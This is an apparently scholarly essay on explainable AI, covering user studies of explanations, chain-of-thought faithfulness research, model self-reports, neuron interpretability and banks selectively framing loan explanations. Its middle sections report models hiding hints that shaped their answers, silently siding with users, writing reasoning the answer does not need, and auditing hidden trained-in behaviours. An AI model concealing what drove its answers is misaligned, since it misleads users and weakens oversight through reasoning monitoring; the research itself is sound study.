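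People also became better at the four questions that the explanation did answer. For SHAP scores, success on those questions rose from 67.6% to 80.4% with the fuller chatbot. If the chatbot had only trained people to choose "cannot tell", they should have become worse at them.

People's ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand hardly changed. Those who misread it most of the time rated it about as easy as those who had learned its limits. Among people who saw SHAP scores, the group told only about the limits understood the explanation better than the group given no help, but rated it as less detailed. If a bank warned customers about what its chart doesn't show, they might learn more but like the chart less.

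### Spotting a wrong answer

People who use chatbots often want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe an answer. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave 125 people problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an argument about such problems but could seldom solve them. Each saw eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. The researchers chose the answers so that half were wrong, and paid participants extra for judging them correctly.

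One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw R1's full reasoning, a summary of it, an argument that the answer was right, or arguments both for and against it. The last column of the table gives the share of explanations that people said helped them understand how the AI reached its answer.

| What people saw with each answer | Right answers they accepted | Wrong answers they accepted | Explanations they found helpful |
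|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | not asked |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 56.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 64.0% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 83.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 72.4% |

Palod and colleagues' figures don't support their conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. People who can tell them apart accept right answers more often than wrong ones, and this gap was 6 percentage points without an explanation and 21 with either the full reasoning or the two-sided arguments. The full reasoning widened the gap by making people accept more right answers, while the two-sided arguments also made them accept fewer wrong ones. The drop in wrong answers accepted, from 54% to 47%, is about seven judgements out of a hundred and could easily be chance.

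The ratings in the last column are more worrying. People most often said that the one-sided argument had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. But a different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote that argument after R1 had answered, so any accurate account of how R1 got there would be luck. R1's own reasoning got the lowest ratings, even though R1 had produced it on the way to its answer.

People's feeling that an explanation had helped them understand was also an unreliable sign that they had judged the answer correctly. When they found R1's reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 36% and judged 67% correctly. The reverse was true of the two-sided arguments, where people judged 64% of answers correctly when they found the arguments helpful and 51% when they didn't.

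The results also depend on how often the model is wrong. Suppose it were right 90% of the time and people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as before. Those who saw the full reasoning would judge 72% of the answers correctly, compared with 90% if they simply accepted every answer.

People's stated opinions of an AI system can also differ from how they treat it. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2023), in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, asked 80 people to guess whether songs had come first or last in the Eurovision Song Contest, then showed them the predictions of a supposed AI system that was right half the time. Half of the participants also read a bogus explanation of each prediction, which ChatGPT had built around a randomly chosen line of the lyrics.

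People with explanations reported slightly more trust in the system, but only seven of them ever switched to its answer, compared with ten of those without. These differences are too small to rely on, especially as only 31 people filled in the questionnaire about trust. But nobody remarked that some explanations mentioned things like the singer's "emotive delivery", although participants knew that the system had seen only the artist's name, the country and the lyrics.

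### Right answers with wrong explanations

An explanation can do harm even when the answer it comes with is correct. In *Don't Be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2025), 160 people classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Everyone classified six buildings alone, then twelve more, then another six alone. For the middle twelve, one group of 40 had no help, and another got the correct style from GPT-4o, a language model. A third group got the correct style with a correct explanation, and the fourth got it with an incorrect one. The incorrect explanations pointed to things visible in the photograph but described the features of a different style.

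The incorrect explanations left people worse at classifying buildings on their own and at describing what distinguishes the styles. These people also did worse on the middle twelve buildings, where the AI had told them the right answer every time, so some of them must have rejected correct answers. Yet they could have checked the explanations at any point, because a button opened a description of all three styles.

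Elgin's useful falsehoods are false in ways that don't matter for the purpose at hand, but these explanations were false about the features people needed to learn. The loan applicant faces a similar danger if the bank tells her that it refused the loan but gives her the wrong idea of why.

### What a test has to ask

Tests of performance can expose an explanation that teaches people nothing, which satisfaction ratings failed to do in the Social Security experiment, but only if they include the right questions. Suppose the bank tests its letters by asking readers to predict its decisions, and all the applicants in the test happen to have low debts and no guarantor. Readers of B ("Your income is below 40") would get every question right, and the bank would conclude that B is as good as C, which lists everything that would have secured the loan. The bank would have to include applicants with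 guarantors or large debts to find out what B's readers had misunderstood. For the same reason, Xuan and colleagues recommend that researchers include questions that people can't answer from the explanation.

People can also perform better without understanding the AI system. Someone who learns what a fork is will solve more chess puzzles, but may not know how the program chose its moves. In the experiments on chess, buildings and exam problems, people learned about the subject or judged answers about it. In the Social Security experiment, the subject and the system were hard to separate, because an answer counted as correct if it agreed with the calculator.

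Of the experiments with human participants, only those by Chromik and colleagues and by Xuan and colleagues tested what people understood about a trained model. Their models had seven and six features, respectively, all with ordinary names. If people misread explanations of such small models, they are unlikely to do better with a network whose features have no names.

The researchers also wrote the actionable explanations by hand, already knowing the right strategy, which is an advantage real explanations usually lack. A program like SHAP might report that a long lifespan raised the recommended age by three years, but it wouldn't add that waiting brings higher monthly payments. These experiments show that a good explanation can teach people something, but not that current methods can produce one automatically.

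*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments on people making decisions or creating things with AI systems, and found no significant evidence that explanations improved the joint results. Joint results are only an indirect measure of understanding, though, because a person may understand a system well and still follow its advice too often.

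Some researchers now use language models in place of human participants. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, collected 2,730 judgements from two language models about forecasts of a household's electricity use. Written explanations didn't make the judgements more accurate on any of five tasks, but they raised the models' stated confidence, and so did placebic text. These results aren't evidence about what people feel, because nobody knows whether a person reading the same text would report the same confidence.

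The human participants weren't typical of people who need explanations either. Most were laypeople who spent less than an hour on an unfamiliar task for a few pounds or dollars. Doctors and loan officers use the same system every day and may learn where its explanations go wrong. Langer's results for large favours also suggest that people examine a reason more carefully when it matters to them, and our applicant has far more at stake than a small bonus.

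But she also lacks the prompt feedback that most of these participants had. Chromik and colleagues showed people their test results within the hour, and most of the online group realised only then how little they had understood. If the applicant misreads B, she may not find out until the next refusal.

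## Whether a language model's account of itself matches what it computed

Suppose the bank uses a language model to read each application, decide whether to lend, and write the letter. The applicant can now write back and ask why. Most people who get an explanation from an AI system today get it this way, by asking a chatbot.

The reply will almost certainly read well, whether or not it is accurate. A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing tokens that are likely to follow the text so far. A model trained on the many explanations people have written for refused loans can produce another, whatever led to this refusal. Developers also train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. The raters can judge whether an explanation is clear and sensible, but they can't compare it with the model's billions of calculations.

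The reply also depends on what the applicant writes. If she asks, "Was it my debts?", the chatbot may well agree, and it may agree just as readily if someone with the same figures asks whether it was income. Pragmatic theorists want explainers to fit a correct account to the person asking, but a chatbot can tailor its reply to her without having a correct account.

### A second piece of text

Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that a model's account of its own output isn't an explanation of the model. When someone asks for an explanation, the model predicts it token by token, just as it predicted the output. It doesn't consult a record of the weights and internal activity that produced the output, so Sarkar thinks the explanation can't be a report of them. The same objection applies when someone asks for the answer and the explanation in one message.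 Sarkar calls such an explanation an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it seems to describe. On this view, LIME and SHAP do count as explanations of the mechanism, since programs calculate them from the model's actual behaviour.

Sarkar gives the example of the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and it replied that they were and could be found in legal databases. That answer couldn't serve as a check because it came from the same model that had invented the cases.

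The weak point in the argument is the claim about access. Most of today's language models are transformers, which draw on the internal states they computed for earlier tokens whenever they produce a new token. The states that led to O are therefore still available while the model writes E. They could influence E, but we can find out whether they do only by experiment.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) makes a different objection, that people have no access to the mechanism of their own brains either, yet we accept their explanations. Sarkar partly agrees, noting that people explain their behaviour well without mentioning neurons. But psychologists have often found that people are wrong about what influenced their choices, so the comparison gives little reason to trust a chatbot's account of itself.

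### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues tested whether models' stated reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples. In some prompts they reordered the answer choices in the examples so that the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often, even when it was wrong, and wrote reasoning to support it. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

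Those models reasoned step by step because they were prompted to. Developers have since trained reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before every answer. Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) summarises tests of two such models by Yanda Chen and colleagues. They asked each model a multiple-choice question with and without a hint. When the hint changed the answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Hints in such tests can be blunt. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) uses "A Stanford professor really thinks that the answer is C." Other hints put the answer in code that appears to grade the question.

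According to The Decoder, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned in 25% of cases the hints it had used, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. For the more troubling kinds of hint, the figures fell to 20% and 29%. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a reader can't take length as a sign of completeness.

Later measurements vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave similar hints to 12 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. The share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. A model's training mattered more than its size. The rates also depended on the scoring method, with three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers giving rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

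Young also searched for keywords and found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suspects that the models suppress the information, but it may also be missing because answers are short and omit most of what came before. Someone who reads only the answer, as most users do, usually won't learn that the hint influenced it.

A planted hint is an odd thing to find in a prompt. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, used something closer to what a personal assistant meets. They asked 15 open-weight models about contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and supplied evidence of the user's own leanings. The evidence was either a summary or raw material such as emails, and it came either in the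 user's message or in what a software tool returned. They then counted how often an answer took the user's side while the reasoning recorded no decision to suit the user:

silent rate = (share of answers that take the user's side) × (1 − share of those whose reasoning records the decision)

If half the answers take the user's side and 40% of those record the decision, the silent rate is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

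Every model had a silent rate 3 to 21 percentage points higher when the evidence came from a tool than when the same wording came in a message. Every model also recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material. Telling models to credit each source narrowed the gap between tool and message for seven models and widened it for four.

However, some of these silent answers may have agreed with the user by chance. Each issue had two sides, so a model that ignored the evidence and picked a side at random would agree half the time. The answers agreed between 43% and 58% of the time, depending on the condition. If models pay less attention to what tools return, more of the agreement in those cases will be coincidence, with no decision to side with the user for the model to record.

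Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, report a test without any planted material. They asked models "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?" The models sometimes answered yes to both and gave plausible arguments each time. The rate was up to 13% for some models, but only 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning turned on. These low figures don't contradict Chen's, because the test detects only reasoning that leads to a contradiction, and a model could rely on something it never mentions and still answer consistently.

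### Reasoning that the answer doesn't need

A model may settle on its answer before it finishes writing its chain of thought, so the chain of thought may be no better as evidence for the applicant than a reply to her question, even though the model writes it before giving the decision. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes, small programs that predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. On easy factual questions, the probes could identify the final answer long before a reader of the text could. By stopping the model as soon as a probe was confident, the researchers cut the text by up to 80% with similar accuracy. On hard science questions, they could cut only 30%. Passages in which the model changed course appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probes also detected a large shift, so those passages do seem to reflect real changes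 inside the model.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the importance of single steps. They cut a chain of thought off just before a step, let the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. Then they did the same with the step included:

importance of a step = P(same answer, given the text up to and including the step) − P(same answer, given only the text before it)

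In one geometry problem, the model wrote that it had perhaps "made an error in the problem setup", and the probability didn't change. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, and the probability rose from about 52% to about 94%. Both steps look like error-checking to a reader.

In the main test, on a small model with 1.7 billion weights, fewer than 2% of steps changed the probability by more than a tenth. Other language models could seldom tell from the text which steps these were. Even after special training, when they picked the 0.5% of steps they rated most important, only 8–16% of their picks were right if the final answer was correct, compared with 55–60% if it was wrong, perhaps because blunders are easier to spot.

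Du and colleagues point out that a step can score zero and still be necessary. If a model always works out part of a logical formula before answering, the step that does this doesn't change the probabilities, because the model would have written something equivalent anyway. So their result means that readers can't tell from the text which steps change the probabilities, not that 98% of the text is unnecessary.

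They also ran a new version of the hint test on 100 stories in which somebody asks whether they behaved badly. At least one step mattered in 58% of the responses without a hint but in only 15% of those with one, because the model was nearly certain from the start to follow the hint. Even when a chain of thought openly mentions the hint, the model may then weigh considerations that make no difference.

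*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compares the reasoning a model gives when it reaches opposite answers to the same question. Reasoning texts for opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as texts for the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning clearly changed along with its answer.

### Reasoning that the answer does need

A model may need its written reasoning to solve a hard problem. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many consecutive steps it can carry out to produce one token. A calculation that needs more steps has to continue through the written text, much as most people need paper for long division. Scott Emmons and colleagues argued in 2025 that reasoning text is much more informative when the model needs it to reach the answer. Du and colleagues' results fit this, since almost every response to the hardest competition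 problems contained at least one step that mattered, while many responses to easy school problems contained none.

But text that a model needs may still not mean what it seems to mean. Mosh Levy and colleagues suggest treating a chain of thought as a place to store the state of a computation. Similarly, a shopper might write "eggs" on her hand to remind herself to phone her brother, who is a farmer. She needs the word, but others who read it would misunderstand it.

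Models may also come to rely less on the text they write. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth", which repeats part of the internal processing before the model writes anything. This lets a model complete more steps without leaving a trace in the text.

Whether the applicant should trust the chain of thought behind her refusal therefore depends on how hard the decision was. Comparing three figures with three thresholds is easy, so she has less reason to trust it than she would if the decision had been hard.

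### How Claude adds 36 and 59

In all these experiments, researchers inferred something about the computation from changes in the answers or from probes. Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked at the computation more directly in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 and traced two parallel pathways. One estimated the sum, and the other worked out its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. If the estimate puts the sum from 88 to 97, the answer must be 95, the only number in that range that ends in 5.

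When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it described the method taught in schools, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. People explain addition this way, so a model trained on their writing is likely to give the same explanation.

The school method predicts Claude's answers very well, because both methods give the right sum. Someone who believed Claude's description would pass any ordinary what-if test about two-digit addition. She would have functional understanding of the model but a false belief about how it works. That belief could matter when the model makes mistakes. A child who forgets to carry gets 85 instead of 95, but a faulty estimate of size could produce an error that the school method wouldn't lead her to expect.

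This is one model and one kind of sum, so we can't infer from it how often self-descriptions are wrong. But it's a clean case, because the model had no obvious reason to give an incorrect account and still described a different process from the one it used.

### Training models to report on themselves

Perhaps models describe themselves badly because nobody has trained them to do it well. Some evidence suggests that they can have the access that Sarkar said they lack. In another study from 2025, Lindsey inserted the internal pattern for a concept, such as text in capital letters, into Claude models and asked whether they noticed an injected thought. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the concept only about 20% of the time. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so when the model succeeded, it must have used its internal states.

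Dillon Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-4o to make choices, for example between flats, using randomly selected weights for features such as natural light. The models then reported these weights fairly accurately, although the weights had never appeared in their training text. Further training on correct reports made them more accurate, including about other kinds of decisions. If the bank's model could do this, it could tell our applicant roughly how much her debts counted. It might do so by predicting its own choices, without any information about the mechanism, but that would matter little to her.

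In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), researchers trained models to describe what their internal features represent, how a change to their internal activity would affect the output, and which parts of the input influenced an answer. With tens of thousands of examples, the models learned to answer new questions of these kinds. They generally described themselves better than another model with similar training could describe them, even when the other model was more capable. We would expect this if a model can draw on information about itself that outsiders lack.

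The correct answers used in this training came from existing interpretability methods, so if a method mislabels a feature, the model learns to repeat the wrong label. Natural language autoencoders don't use such labels, but they are still open to Šekrst and Geld's criticism that a description can identify an internal state without explaining anything. So trained self-report can at best be as good as our other ways of finding out what happens inside a network.

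### Changing the network to test a claim about it

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability test such claims by intervention. They form a hypothesis about what some part of the network does, change only that part, and see whether the output changes as predicted. Lindsey and colleagues' Dallas experiment, which swapped Texas for California inside Claude, was one such test.

The best interventions are those where rival hypotheses predict different results. For the sum 36 + 59, we could replace "6 and 9" with "2 and 2" in the pathway for the last digit. If Claude used the school method, there would be nothing to carry, and it should answer 84. If it combines a last digit with a separate estimate of size, it should answer 94, because the estimate would still be in the low nineties. We could test a chatbot's own account of the addition in the same way, and on the evidence above it would fail.

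Interventions can mislead too. A network may compensate when researchers switch one part off, so seeing no effect doesn't prove that the part was unused. An intervention that puts the network into a state that never occurs naturally may also produce behaviour the network wouldn't otherwise show.

Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out what an explanation in this field should be like:

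- It concerns the network itself, and not the product built around it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network.
- It traces a chain of causes from the input to the output.
- It is falsifiable, so that some result would count against it.

They also want an explanation to match both the network's intermediate states and its outputs. Claude's story about carrying the 1 doesn't match the intermediate states. In a companion paper they add further virtues, including simplicity and being "hard to vary", an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. If we can change the details of an explanation and it accounts for the facts just as well, those details weren't explaining anything. The chatbot's reply to our applicant is easy to vary, because she would have found it equally convincing if it had said "debts" instead of "income".

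These standards are objectivist, and stricter than Páez's or Fleisher's. In practice, though, researchers simplify heavily. The features in the Dallas experiment came from a second network trained to imitate parts of Claude. This network is effectively a surrogate model, but it is more trustworthy than the ones Rudin criticized because the researchers checked its implications by intervening on Claude itself.

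### Labels for neurons

Researchers turned to such second networks because they had given up on reading the first one directly. The obvious way to read a network is to interpret its single neurons, whose activations are numbers that rise or fall with the input. Anthropic (2023) wrote that many neurons respond to mixtures of seemingly unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A rater in that project scored the interpretability of neurons in a small language model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median score was 0.

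In late 2026, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neurons in one open model with 32 billion weights have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata, who helped discover some of the famous muddled neurons, now thinks researchers misread them. The 90% figure depends on how weak an activation can be and still be counted, and on what qualifies as a single job. Cammarata warns against relying on it too heavily.

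Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what makes it fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. Earlier that year, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that researchers can trace computations using about as few neurons as features from a second network.

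A label for a neuron is still a brief interpretation written by a person or a program. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the word "John" to the output in two different settings, a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. An automated description, based on when the neuron activates, doesn't mention John. Someone who read only this description could find it sensible and have no idea what the neuron does. Even networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, can yield features that score respectably on the usual summary measures, much like the heat maps that didn't depend on the model.

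So a label needs testing as much as a chatbot's reply does. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to write descriptions of neurons and then gave the descriptions to another model. Using only a description, that model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random passages seldom mention any particular topic. The label "American states" would do well even for a neuron that responds only to Colorado. In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and substituted the activations that its description predicted. For strong activations, this repaired 73% of the repairable damage. A vague label would have done much worse, because it would have activated the neuron in the wrong places.

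### Understanding for whom

A network can be hard to understand even when each of its neurons is readable. Tigges and colleagues found that they could switch off the weakest 92.2% of the activations they studied, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) allowed the same 2.9% rise in error in 23 models of different sizes. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. Across one family of models, the number rose from about 14,000 neurons per token to about 286,000. Reading 286,000 neuron labels at one a second would take more than three days for a single token of the applicant's letter.

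Specialists look for the few neurons that bear on a particular question. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that neurons helped an auditor find behaviours that somebody had hidden in a model by further training. It also reports that most of the methods tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An auditor who learns this understands something about the model that talking to it would not have revealed, and she can predict what would happen if someone undid the hiding.

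This is objectual understanding, or at least part of it, and the auditor is the one who has it. If the auditor tells the applicant that the bank's model contains a neuron for unpaid debts, and that switching it off turns the refusal into an approval, the applicant has learned a true cause of her refusal from a reliable source. She still doesn't know how large a debt she could have and still be approved, or whether a guarantor would help. She has taken the explanation on trust, like Strevens's student who has heard that Newton's laws entail Kepler's.

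Sarkar thinks users mostly don't need to know the mechanism. Someone who asks a chatbot for a spreadsheet formula wants to know what the formula does and whether it's right. A chatbot's "exoplanation" can help with that, because the user can check it against the spreadsheet. Sarkar would have chatbots warn people that exoplanations don't describe how the model works, and then offer arguments for and against the answer. This is good advice for formulas, and for medical or legal questions where the user can look at independent evidence. It doesn't help our applicant much, because she wants to know what this model will do with her next application, and she can't learn that from arguments for and against lending to her.

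The bank can find that out without consulting the model's account of itself or examining its neurons. It can run the model fifty times on her application with a guarantor added and fifty times with her debts reduced, and count the approvals. She would then have C, or something close to it, with an approval rate for each change. If the results were strange, for example if changing only her first name raised approvals, the bank would need a specialist to find out why.

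## Who decides what an explanation is for

The bank may prefer not to hire that specialist. If changing an applicant's first name raises approvals, the bank would rather not tell her, although that is the explanation she most needs. Even in less alarming cases, a bank has reason to prefer explanations that reduce complaints, shorten phone calls and keep competitors from copying its thresholds. Pragmatic theorists think a good explanation serves the relevant purpose, but somebody has to decide which purpose that is. The bank usually decides first, because it writes the letter.

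### Reassuring the doctors

Nyrup and Robinson took their main example from a military hospital in Beijing, where doctors use a model to predict whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness. In tests, the model correctly predicted seven of eight recoveries in patients whom doctors had scored below 7 for signs of consciousness, which is low enough for a family to legally withdraw life support. The model's makers wrote that its interpretability provides "a window to reassure physicians and scientists" about the features it relies on.

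A doctor can feel reassured by an explanation, perhaps just an attractive chart, without being able to infer anything new from it. Nyrup and Robinson don't treat reassurance as the whole aim. They point out that doctors and scientists could want it for many different reasons, and for each reason they ask what the person would need to be able to infer. From this, they conclude that the model is highly explainable to researchers, but less so to a doctor deciding whether to use it on a different population.

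They also consider a doctor who already uses the model and has to combine its predictions with other evidence. Suppose half of all patients recover, and the model correctly predicts the outcome for 88% of each group. It predicts that a certain patient will recover, so her chance is 88%. The doctor then orders a blood test for an enzyme that is three times as common in patients who recover, and it comes back positive. If the enzyme has nothing to do with the brain activity the model measures, the odds rise from 88:12 to 264:12, or a chance of about 96%. If that brain activity produces the enzyme, the test may add nothing, leaving the chance at 88%. The model's nine weights don't show which is true, so a doctor who found them reassuring could easily be too confident.

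So Nyrup and Robinson choose purposes that an explanation can't serve just by placating people, unlike the purpose they replace. But the choice is their own. Their theory, explanatory pragmatism, lets whoever is assessing an explanation set its purpose, so we can say what a doctor ought to be able to infer from it, whatever she wants. Other people may choose different purposes, and Nyrup and Robinson leave such disagreements to ethics. Medical ethics already gives patients a strong claim to the truth about their condition. A bank's customers have some legal rights to an explanation, but the bank still has a lot of choice about what to tell them.

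### True sentences that mislead

Nyrup and Robinson argue that misleading explanations depend on honest ones, much as lies depend on honest assertions. This explains well why misleading explanations work, but it is less help in identifying them. We can identify a lie by comparing what someone said with what she believed, but that test doesn't rule out B ("Your income is below 40"), because the bank believes B and B is true. Nor can we object to B merely because it leaves something out, since every explanation does. Even C, which lists everything that would have secured the loan, omits why the bank chose those thresholds.

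The problem with B is visible only in its effect on the reader. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*, judge an explanation's success partly by what the recipient understands from it, not just by the information it contains. Harding and colleagues' formula gives B a negative score for a similar reason. Nyrup and Robinson can criticise B too, if its purpose is to help the applicant get a loan. But the bank could say that it meant B only to let customers check its records for mistakes. B serves that purpose very well, as it did for the woman whose income a clerk had mistyped. If the bank can name the purpose after writing the letter, it can nearly always find one that the letter serves.

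The bank's motive is also hard to establish. It might have sent B because loans with guarantors involve extra paperwork, or because a hurried clerk thought one reason was enough. Either way, the applicant would get the same letter and make the same mistake. A rule against misleading motives would be hard to enforce without evidence from inside the bank.

### How much there is to choose from

A bank that wants to select among truths has plenty of them, even with our three-part rule. Here are four correct explanations of the same refusal:

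| Method | Income | Debt ratio | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, compared with an approved customer who has no guarantor | −1/2 | −1/2 | 0 |
| SHAP, compared with an approved customer who has one | −1/6 | −1/6 | −2/3 |
| Local surrogate, fitted to similar applications | no effect | no effect | decides everything |
| Smallest counterfactual, if adding a guarantor counts as a big change | raise to 40 | cut to 0.3 | no change |

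If the bank would rather not mention guarantors, it can use the first or last method, and an expert who checked its arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

Methods also give conflicting explanations of real models. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, found that leading methods often do so, and asked data scientists how they handle it. They concluded that nobody has an official or consistent way to resolve such conflicts. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, cite later work in which SHAP and LIME rarely agreed. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou add that even a single method can produce several explanations of one output.

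Researchers have proposed many measures of how faithful an explanation is, but *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics* reports that these measures also disagree with one another, for models that classify tables of data. So even if the bank were required to use the most faithful explanation, it could choose an explanation first and then look for a measure that favours it.

The number of true counterfactuals grows quickly as models get more complicated. Suppose a bank approves anyone who passes at least five of ten tests, and an applicant passes two. She needs to pass any three of the other eight, which can be chosen in 56 ways. Each of the 56 gives a true counterfactual, and none includes more tests than she needs. If one of the eight tests is whether she has bought the bank's own insurance, 21 of the 56 include buying it. The bank could recommend its insurance to every such applicant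 without saying anything false.

Companies might also sell this kind of influence to others. *Algorithmic Explanations as Ad Opportunities*, whose subtitle calls the idea "a double-edged sword", proposes a platform that would combine explanations of decisions with automated advertising, partly because few companies have found a way to make money from explaining things to consumers. The platform might bring explanations to people who now get none. But if a debt-consolidation lender paid for each customer the platform sent it, the platform would earn more by telling applicants about their debts than about guarantors.

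### Explanation hacking

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Explanation Hacking*, think this sort of abuse is a particular danger with recourse explanations, which describe feasible steps that would get people a better decision. The name recalls p-hacking, in which researchers try one analysis after another until a result looks significant and then publish only that one. A bank with 56 true counterfactuals can similarly look through them and disclose only the one that suits it.

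Recourse explanations can placate applicants even though they give them something to do, because the demand for feasible steps provides a respectable reason to leave things out. The bank in the earlier example withheld the fact that being a man would have been enough to get the loan. A program that lists only feasible steps would omit this automatically, without anyone at the bank deciding to hide it, because the applicant can't act on it. She would get practical advice on her income and never learn that she had grounds for a complaint.

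Recourse advice can also go out of date because people follow it. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) points out that when many applicants act on the same recommendation, the data change, and the company may refit its model and move the threshold. If a bank tells thousands of people to earn 40, for example, many will take on overtime for a few months. Customers who earn 40 may then repay less often than before, and the refitted model may require 43. A better explanation wouldn't necessarily help the people who had already reached 40, but a promise to honour the old threshold for a year would.

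Sullivan and Kasirzadeh recommend that explanations of AI decisions aim at understanding rather than at recommending steps to the applicant. This would help in the case of sex discrimination. Someone who doesn't know that sex affects the bank's decisions will wrongly predict how it treats men, so an explanation aimed at understanding would have to mention that effect. But no letter can convey everything about a large model, so somebody still has to decide which parts of it the applicant should understand. According to Sullivan's own work on idealization, whether an explanation deceives depends partly on its purpose. A bank could choose what to help people understand with the same motives it had when choosing which steps to recommend.

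### Explanations that could turn out wrong

A stricter rule might limit the bank's choices even if no one agrees on what the explanation is for. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) propose that explanations based on XAI methods should make testable predictions, at least when scientists use them to learn about the world. Without such predictions, the explanations risk being "just so stories" that fit whatever we observe.

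They use scurvy to show what a recipe lacks. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured it, and from 1797 the British navy gave every sailor a daily ration. For more than a century afterwards, the remedy sometimes failed and nobody knew why. Scientists could explain the failures once they had identified vitamin C. Boiling the juice, storing it in copper, and replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes had all made the remedy much less effective.

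To compare rival explanations, Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

power = [P(H | E) − P(H | not E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not E)]

Here P(H | E) is the probability of H given E. The measure ranges from −1, when H would perfectly explain the absence of E, to 1, when H perfectly explains E. A good test produces evidence that one hypothesis explains but its rival doesn't.

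Suppose our applicant has two hypotheses left that would both account for the refusal: either only her income counted against her, or her debts did too. Someone at the bank then runs the model with an income of 45 and the same debts, and she is refused again. This outcome is certain if her debts matter and impossible if they don't, so one run is enough to settle the question. The hypothesis about debts scores (1 − 0)/(1 + 0) = 1, and the hypothesis that only income mattered scores (0 − 1)/(0 + 1) = −1.

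Pharmacologists have done something similar with SHAP. They trained models to recognise chemical compounds that act on two targets in the body instead of one. For some of these compounds, the SHAP scores highlighted the caffeine part of the molecule, which suggested that caffeine might be responsible. The researchers then searched the literature, which could have contradicted this idea, and found an independent study in which other molecules containing caffeine also acted on two targets. Boge and Mosig are less impressed when a heat map highlights tissue that pathologists already associated with a kind of tumour, because that explanation relies on existing knowledge and predicts nothing new.

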